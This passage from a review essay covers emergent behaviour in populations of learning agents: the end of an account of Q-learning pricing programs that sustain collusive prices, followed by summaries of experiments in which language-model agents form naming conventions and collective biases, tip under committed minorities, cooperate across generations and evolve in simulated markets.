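Calvano and colleagues' 2020 paper gave evidence that the programs learn something close to an equilibrium. In about half of the runs, neither program could gain by changing its final strategy along the path they actually followed, and the average loss from not making the best single change was 0.2%. In 2023 Calvano and colleagues argued that the collusion was genuine because the programs responded to price cuts and the result depended on how much the programs valued future profit.

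Lopes de Moraes and De Losso agree that a single price cut is usually unprofitable. In 92% of their pairs, the later losses outweighed the immediate gain. But they also calculated the best possible plan against each trained partner, which may involve many price changes. That plan would have raised discounted profit by 17.5% on average, and in all but one of the 1,024 pairs at least one program could have gained. The programs never find these plans because they have stopped exploring.

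Longer training reduces this gap but doesn't eliminate it. In five pairs trained until their strategies stopped changing, the best plan still gained 10.4%. This sample is small, and strategies stop changing when exploration fades, even if the programs haven't found their best replies. Learners with rapidly shrinking steps can similarly stop short of equilibrium.

Another objection is that the programs learn slowly. Two million rounds would take about 228 years if firms changed their prices every hour, and nearly four years if they did so every minute. Firms could train their programs in simulation first, but the rematching experiment suggests that programs trained separately would lose most of their coordination when paired. In Calvano and colleagues' own rematching test, programs that kept learning recovered part of that coordination after tens of thousands more rounds.

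Newer algorithms may weaken this objection. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) finds that learners with neural networks reach collusive strategies faster than Q-learning does and begin raising prices as soon as they can. This happened in only some runs, so the probability of collusion matters as much as its speed.

The criticism is a strong explanation of why prices stay high, but the high prices still harm customers, who pay them until the programs discover a better reply. That may never happen if exploration is switched off. The criticism does affect which remedies are likely to work. A regulator could not expect to find a threat of punishment to prohibit, but could require programs to keep exploring or to change partners from time to time. A single change of partners would not be enough, because programs that go on learning can coordinate again.

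## What do experiments with populations of language models show?

A language model is a program that produces text in response to other text, called a prompt. Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its responses. In all the experiments below, the weights stay fixed after training, and only the prompt changes as the agents learn. The prompt may contain a record of an agent's recent encounters, or a strategy or set of instructions inherited from earlier agents. Two agents that run on the same model can therefore behave differently if they have had different experiences.

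The state of such a society is the text that every agent currently carries, together with anything else that affects later behaviour, such as money. The learning rule is whatever the model does with that text, so nobody can write it as a short equation. But researchers can measure it by giving the model any history and recording how often it chooses each action.

### The naming game

In the naming game, two randomly paired agents each choose a word from a fixed list without seeing the other's choice, and both score points if the words match. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had language models play it. Each agent gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch, whichever words they chose. The researchers gave each agent the rules and its last five encounters, and asked it to make the choice that would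 earn it the most points. They did not tell the agent that it belonged to a population, and they rewarded agreement only within each pair.

Ashery and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Meta's Llama, with between 20 and 40 runs for each model. Most populations had 24 agents and a list of ten letters. A population round had as many encounters as there were agents. With every model, the agents in a population came to share a single letter, and with all but the oldest model they did so by round 15, after about 30 encounters per agent. Populations of 200 agents and lists of 26 letters also led to agreement.

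Some letters won far more often than others, even though all of them gave the same reward, and the letters that won most often differed between models.

### A bias that no single agent shows

Populations sometimes settle on a letter because the model favours it from the start. Agents that could choose from the whole alphabet overwhelmingly picked A, and their populations settled on A. But when the list contained only Q and M, none of the four models showed a significant preference in an agent's first choice, and populations of each model still settled on one letter more often than the other.

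Ashery and colleagues traced the bias in Llama 3.1 through an agent's first three choices. The agent picked M 51% of the time on its first choice and 49% on its second, neither significantly different from 50%. It nearly always repeated its letter after a match and switched after a mismatch. By the third choice, it picked M 56% of the time.

The difference came mainly from how the model handled mixed histories. An agent that had played Q while its partner played M, and then M while its partner played Q, chose M 55% of the time. When the letters were swapped throughout the history, it chose M 85% of the time, whereas a model that treated the letters alike would have chosen it 45% of the time. Agents that favour M after such histories expose their partners to it more often, so the population drifts towards M. A version of the model without instruction-following training also showed a bias,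 so that training cannot be the only cause.

### Why large populations are more predictable

An agent that chooses between two words and has a memory of five encounters can have only 1,365 different memories. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) recorded a model's choice probabilities for each memory, so they could simulate large populations without running the model again. They tested four models, including GPT-4o, on eleven word pairs from a benchmark of social stereotypes, with 1,000 runs per condition.

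In small populations, either word could win. As the population grew, one word won a larger share of runs, until it won every run that reached agreement. This happened at population sizes ranging from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

Group size matters because chance affects the initial split more in a small group. If agents at first choose independently and evenly between two words, the share that picks a given word has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points among 24 agents, but only half a point among 10,000. A small group can therefore start with a large accidental majority, which its members then copy. In a large group, the split starts close to even, and the bias of the model they share decides the result.

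That bias can strengthen or reverse an individual preference, or create a preference where none existed. Individual agents of all four models had nearly the same initial tendency when choosing between "her" and "his", but populations of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her", and populations of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his".

Identical results in every large run do not imply a single attractor, because every run begins in the same state, with all memories empty. To find the other attractors, Flint and colleagues wrote an equation for an infinitely large population. If xₖ is the share of agents with memory k,

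xₖ′ = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢxⱼPₖ(i, j),

where Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i has memory k after it meets an agent with memory j. The first term counts agents whose memory changes from k, and the double sum counts those who arrive at k.

They then checked whether each word's consensus survives small disturbances. For some word pairs, both are stable, so a large population that already used the less favoured word would keep it. A population that starts with empty memories is in the favoured word's basin of attraction. For other pairs, only the favoured word's consensus is stable. In large Llama populations, two pairs led to no consensus, and both words stayed in use.

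If the model gives every word at least a tiny probability after every history, even a stable consensus in a finite population is only metastable, meaning it can last a long time but will eventually break down.

### How large a minority overturns a convention?

Ashery and colleagues tested conventions by starting with full agreement on one word and adding committed agents, who always used the other. Below a certain number of committed agents, the rest largely kept their convention, and above it they all switched. In comparable experiments with people, about 25% of the group had to be committed. For language models, the figure ranged from 2% (one agent of 48) to 67% (16 of 24), depending on the model and on which word was already in use.

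In Llama 3.1 populations, agreement on the weaker word collapsed even without committed agents, so it was not an attractor. In populations of the other three models, both conventions held until enough committed agents joined. This is more direct evidence of several attractors than a count of which word wins when agents start with empty memories.

The thresholds also depend on how long the experimenter waits. For most models, Ashery and colleagues looked for the smallest group that could overturn the convention within 30 population rounds. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026) studied simpler simulated agents, which copy the majority around them while committed agents move through the network. In many settings, the committed minority always won eventually. These agents are not language models, but the result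 shows how a convention that survives a short test may still be overturned later.

*Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) extended the measurements to sets of eight conventions and four other models, mostly using an equation for very large populations. The size of the committed group needed to overturn a convention depended on both that convention and its challenger, so a convention can only be called stable relative to a particular alternative. In one pair, a committed group of 3% was enough to change the convention in one direction, but changing it back took more than 63%.

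The study also found path dependence. The conventions a population can easily reach depend on its current one, and therefore on its earlier ones. A change that is hard to make directly is occasionally easier in stages, as in the earlier example where hunters moved from hare to stag by way of deer. However, fewer than one in ten routes through a single intermediate convention took less total commitment than the direct change. These thresholds measure resistance to sustained pressure, so they do not give the long-run probabilities that would follow from random errors.

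### Memory and networks

In the experiments described so far, any agent could meet any other. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) placed 16 agents on each of eight fixed networks, where every agent had three neighbours. Four networks linked all agents by short paths. The other four, which they call centralised, had longer paths or tight clusters with few connections between them. The agents ran on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, chose among ten letters and remembered their last 2, 5 or 10 encounters. Each of the 24 combinations of network and memory length had 18 runs.

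Agents in centralised networks consistently kept more competing letters in use. A longer memory made agents settle more slowly in the well-connected networks and faster in the centralised ones. In the centralised networks, however, settling faster meant getting stuck in a split sooner rather than agreeing sooner.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also found that the agents' choices fit fictitious play well: the agents responded mostly to what their partners had recently chosen, rather than to which letters had earned them the most. This may explain why splits persist. Suppose an agent meets three neighbours equally often, and two use C while one uses D. The agent earns an average of 50 points per encounter by choosing C and 0 by choosing D, so it has no reason to switch to D, even if most of the wider population uses it.

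A longer memory makes the agent less likely to leave its local convention by accident. If it picks the letter it has seen most often and breaks ties at random, it chooses D one time in three with a memory of 2, but only about one time in seven with a memory of 10. This would explain the faster lock-in within clusters, although Mehdizadeh and Hilbert did not test this mechanism separately.

Simulations of much larger networks gave different results. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) used the choice probabilities from the 2025 study to simulate between 1,000 and 100,000 agents. Apart from the two Llama word pairs that do not converge when any two agents can meet, all 42 combinations of model and word pair reached agreement in every run on every network. Agreement took up to twelve times as long on the sparsest networks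 as in a fully connected population. The sparsest networks also restored agreement for one of the two exceptional pairs, because agents who repeatedly meet the same neighbours develop related memories.

In 40 of the 42 combinations, the same word won most runs on every network. In the other two, both with GPT-4o, the winning word depended on the network. With 100,000 agents, "she" always won when any two agents could meet, and "he" always won when each agent had four fixed neighbours. This reversal became more consistent as the population grew, so chance cannot explain it. The network is part of the learning system and can move the boundary between basins of attraction, or the starting point relative to that boundary.

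These results may be compatible with the splits that Mehdizadeh and Hilbert found. Passaro and colleagues used random networks without tight clusters, offered two words instead of ten, and ran their simulations for up to 100,000 population rounds. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert stopped their 16-agent runs after 100 rounds, so some of the splits may have been metastable.

Passaro and colleagues found that the number of committed agents a minority needs to overturn a convention depends strongly on their positions in the network, and that for most models a convention is easier to overturn in a networked population than in a fully connected one. Tests in which any two agents can meet can therefore overstate how secure a convention is.

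### Do the models already know the game?

The naming game has appeared in scientific papers for decades, and language models train on such papers. A model that recognises the set-up may therefore know that players are supposed to converge. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that researchers therefore cannot tell whether a convention emerged from interaction or reflects prior knowledge of the game.

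*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) argues that recognising a game does not prove that a model will ignore the prompt and reproduce a memorised result. It adds that the strength and direction of the collective bias differ between models, which is hard to explain by knowledge of the game alone. Ashery and colleagues had already tried two rewritten prompts and replaced the letters with random six-character strings, and biased agreement still appeared each time.

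Prior knowledge plausibly explains why the agents copy each other so readily. It explains less well which word wins, since the payoffs treat all words alike and no one has published a claim that M should beat Q. Training data could still have given the model arbitrary associations with particular symbols or histories. The origin of the agents' learning rule makes no difference to where these populations end up, but it matters a great deal for predicting what the same models would do in an unfamiliar situation.

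### Two incentives near balance

Incentives are rarely as symmetrical as in the naming game. *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (Qian, 2026) tested populations with two competing rewards. The study was pre-registered: Qian published the predictions and analysis rules before running it. The agents were 20 copies of Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model than those in the earlier naming-game experiments.

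In each of 18 rounds, every agent chose one of 16 positions, numbered 0 to 15. One reward peaked at position 12 and fell to zero at position 0. A separate bonus, representing a designer's control, was available only at position 0. Agents also earned a small amount for choosing the same position as their neighbours. Qian tested three levels of each incentive, with eight runs for each of the nine combinations. The table shows the population's average distance from position 0.

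| Bonus at position 0 | Peak reward of 3 | Peak reward of 8.4 | Peak reward of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.2 | 11.9 | 12.0 |
| 6 | 0.0 | 10.6 | 11.9 |
| 18 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.6 |

The theory being tested predicted that this distance would change smoothly with the two incentives, provided that the agents remained spread out. The agents instead clustered together, and the variance of their positions never exceeded 4.85 in the 72 runs and had a median of 0, compared with 21.25 if they had chosen positions at random. Under the pre-registered rules, the results therefore counted neither for nor against the theory. In every run where the bonus was larger than the peak reward, all 20 agents gathered at position 0.

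In the three combinations where the bonus was between two thirds and three quarters of the peak reward, most runs ended near position 12, but one or two ended elsewhere. With a bonus of 6 and a peak reward of 8.4, seven runs finished at average distances between 10 and 14.6, and one finished at 0.3. These eight runs differed only by chance. There seem to be two attractors, with chance events early in a run determining which one it reaches, though 18 rounds are too few to show that both are permanent. The probability of the rarer outcome is also very uncertain, since one run in eight gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.3% to 53%.

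Qian scored these runs by their distance from the designer's target, not by what the agents earned. Excluding the small reward for matching neighbours, an agent earns 6 at position 0 and 8.4 at position 12, so agents earned the least in the run that came closest to the target.

Earlier tests with a much smaller language model had failed for a different reason. In one, the agents stayed scattered almost at random under every combination of incentives. The sharp switch between outcomes has therefore been shown in only one capable model, and Qian has not yet repeated the test with models from other companies.

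A second experiment in the same study shows that chance can leave equally informed agents with unequal wealth. Agents bet against each other for 40 rounds, and each round's winners shared the pool. Two agents that received identical information should have ended with equal wealth, but did so in only two of the four runs that Qian could score. An agent that bet everything on the wrong result had nothing left to bet with, so a single unlucky response had a permanent effect.

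### Cooperation across generations

The most direct evidence on welfare, and some of the oldest, comes from *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024). It used the donor game, in which one agent gives up part of its resources and the recipient gets twice that amount. Twelve agents start with 10 units each and play 12 rounds with changing partners, alternating between donor and recipient. Donors see how the recipient treated its last partner, and a little of what happened before that. No two agents meet twice, so donors have to rely on reputation.

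Vallinder and Hughes carried the six most successful agents of each generation into the next and added six new agents, which read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. They did five runs of ten generations with each of three models, and measured welfare as average resources at the end of a game.

That measure is very sensitive to generosity because gifts compound. If nobody gives anything, the average stays at 10. If everyone always gives half, it reaches about 394, and if everyone gives everything, it reaches 30,720. In that last case, the half of the agents who received last finish a game with 61,440, and the other half finish with nothing. Vallinder and Hughes therefore played every game twice with the roles reversed and averaged each agent's results.

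Populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative over the generations, Gemini 1.5 Flash populations improved little, and GPT-4o populations became less generous. All three models are now well out of date, so their ranking matters little now, but the variation between runs of the same model is still informative. Only three of the five Claude populations became highly cooperative.

In the first generation, the three successful populations gave an average of 50%, 53% and 54% of their resources, and the two that failed gave 44% and 47%. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a threshold of initial generosity separates societies that learn to cooperate from those that do not. Such a threshold would be a border between two basins, as in the stag hunt. But even if initial generosity made no difference, the two failures would have had the two lowest starting values one time in ten. Starting many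 populations at chosen levels of generosity would be a much better test.

When donors could spend some of their own resources to destroy some of a recipient's, welfare rose in the Claude populations and changed little in the GPT-4o populations. Gemini agents used this punishment in 14% of encounters and ended up considerably poorer. An institution that helps one population of learners can therefore harm another under the same rules.

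### Separating selection from drift

Behaviour can change over generations for reasons other than success. New agents might be more generous because Claude tends to add generosity whenever it rewrites a strategy. This mutation bias would push every run in the same direction, and Vallinder and Hughes acknowledged that they could not rule it out. Random copying can also make one strategy common by chance, which biologists call drift.

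*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) dealt with this problem by adding a neutral condition. Twenty agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered arithmetic questions for 25 rounds. They differed only in their instructions, received no feedback and had no memory of earlier rounds. When an agent ran out of money, a new agent replaced it, using a rewritten copy of the instructions of one of the five most profitable survivors.

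In both markets, agents earned 100 units for each answer. In one, they also paid a fine of 500 units for each wrong answer. In the other, mistakes carried no fine, but agents paid 1 unit for every token (a short piece of text) they produced. The neutral condition had no money. Two randomly chosen agents left each round, and randomly chosen agents supplied the instructions for their replacements. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each condition ten times.

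| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for mistakes | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Accuracy rose by 29 percentage points in the neutral condition. The rise was not statistically significant with ten runs, but it could well reflect a tendency to write more elaborate instructions. Because of it, the estimated effects of the fine and the token charge depend on the baseline. Accuracy under the fine ended 57 points above its first-round level but 27 points above the neutral condition. Under the token charge, it ended 27 points below its first-round level and 57 points below the neutral condition. Both differences from the neutral condition were significant, as was the fall in token use under the charge. The rise in token use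 under the fine was not significant, so selection may not have caused it.

The ancestry of the instructions shows drift. Even without selection, an average of only 6.7 of the 20 original sets had descendants in the last round. Under the token charge the average was only 1.3, and in eight of ten runs every surviving agent descended from a single founder. The winning founder could differ from run to run, but behaviour did not differ much, so history seems to have affected the ancestry in these markets but not the outcome. No run under the token charge ended with higher accuracy than any run under the fine.

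Agents and customers also both did poorly in the token market. By the last round, agents were still losing 60 units per question on average, and customers received a correct answer only one time in ten. Nobody had told the agents what the rule was, so they had not learned to exploit it. Short answers survived because they cost less, but they are usually wrong on hard arithmetic.

### Several attractors or a shared bias?

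If every run ends the same way, the agents may simply share a bias. If runs end differently, there may be several attractors, or the runs may have stopped too early. The strongest evidence for several attractors is that populations started in different states stay in them.

| Study | Runs per condition | Evidence about attractors | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashery and colleagues | 20 to 40 for ten letters | Several, from conventions that resist small committed groups | Only through matches |
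| Flint and colleagues, 2025 | 1,000 | Several for some word pairs, a shared bias for others | Only through matches |
| Flint and colleagues, 2026 | Mostly calculated from an equation | Several, with thresholds that depend on the pair | Not compared |
| Mehdizadeh and Hilbert | 18 | Agreement or lasting splits, over a short horizon | Only through matches |
| Passaro and colleagues | 300 to 1,000 | Mostly a shared bias from empty memories, and established conventions that resist small groups | Only through matches |
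| Qian | 8 | Probably two when incentives are near balance | Wealth, in the betting market |
| Vallinder and Hughes | 5 | Possibly two for one model | Average resources |
| Pilgrim and colleagues | 10 | One kind of behaviour in each market | Accuracy and costs |

In the naming game, the average payoff per encounter is 150s − 50 points, where s is the success rate. Full agreement therefore earns every agent 100 points, whichever word they agree on. A population with two local conventions earns an average of 70 if a fifth of encounters are between agents with different conventions. These experiments can measure how much payoff a population loses by splitting, but they cannot show a population locked into a convention that is worse for its members. The donor game is the only experiment in which populations of the same model, under the same rules, have reached very different levels of measured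 welfare, and that result comes from five runs.

Every population in these studies consisted of copies of one model. Copies share their biases, which is why large groups of them are predictable. In a mixed population, agents that favour "her" would interact with agents that favour "his", and testing each model separately would not reveal the number of attractors or the size of their basins.
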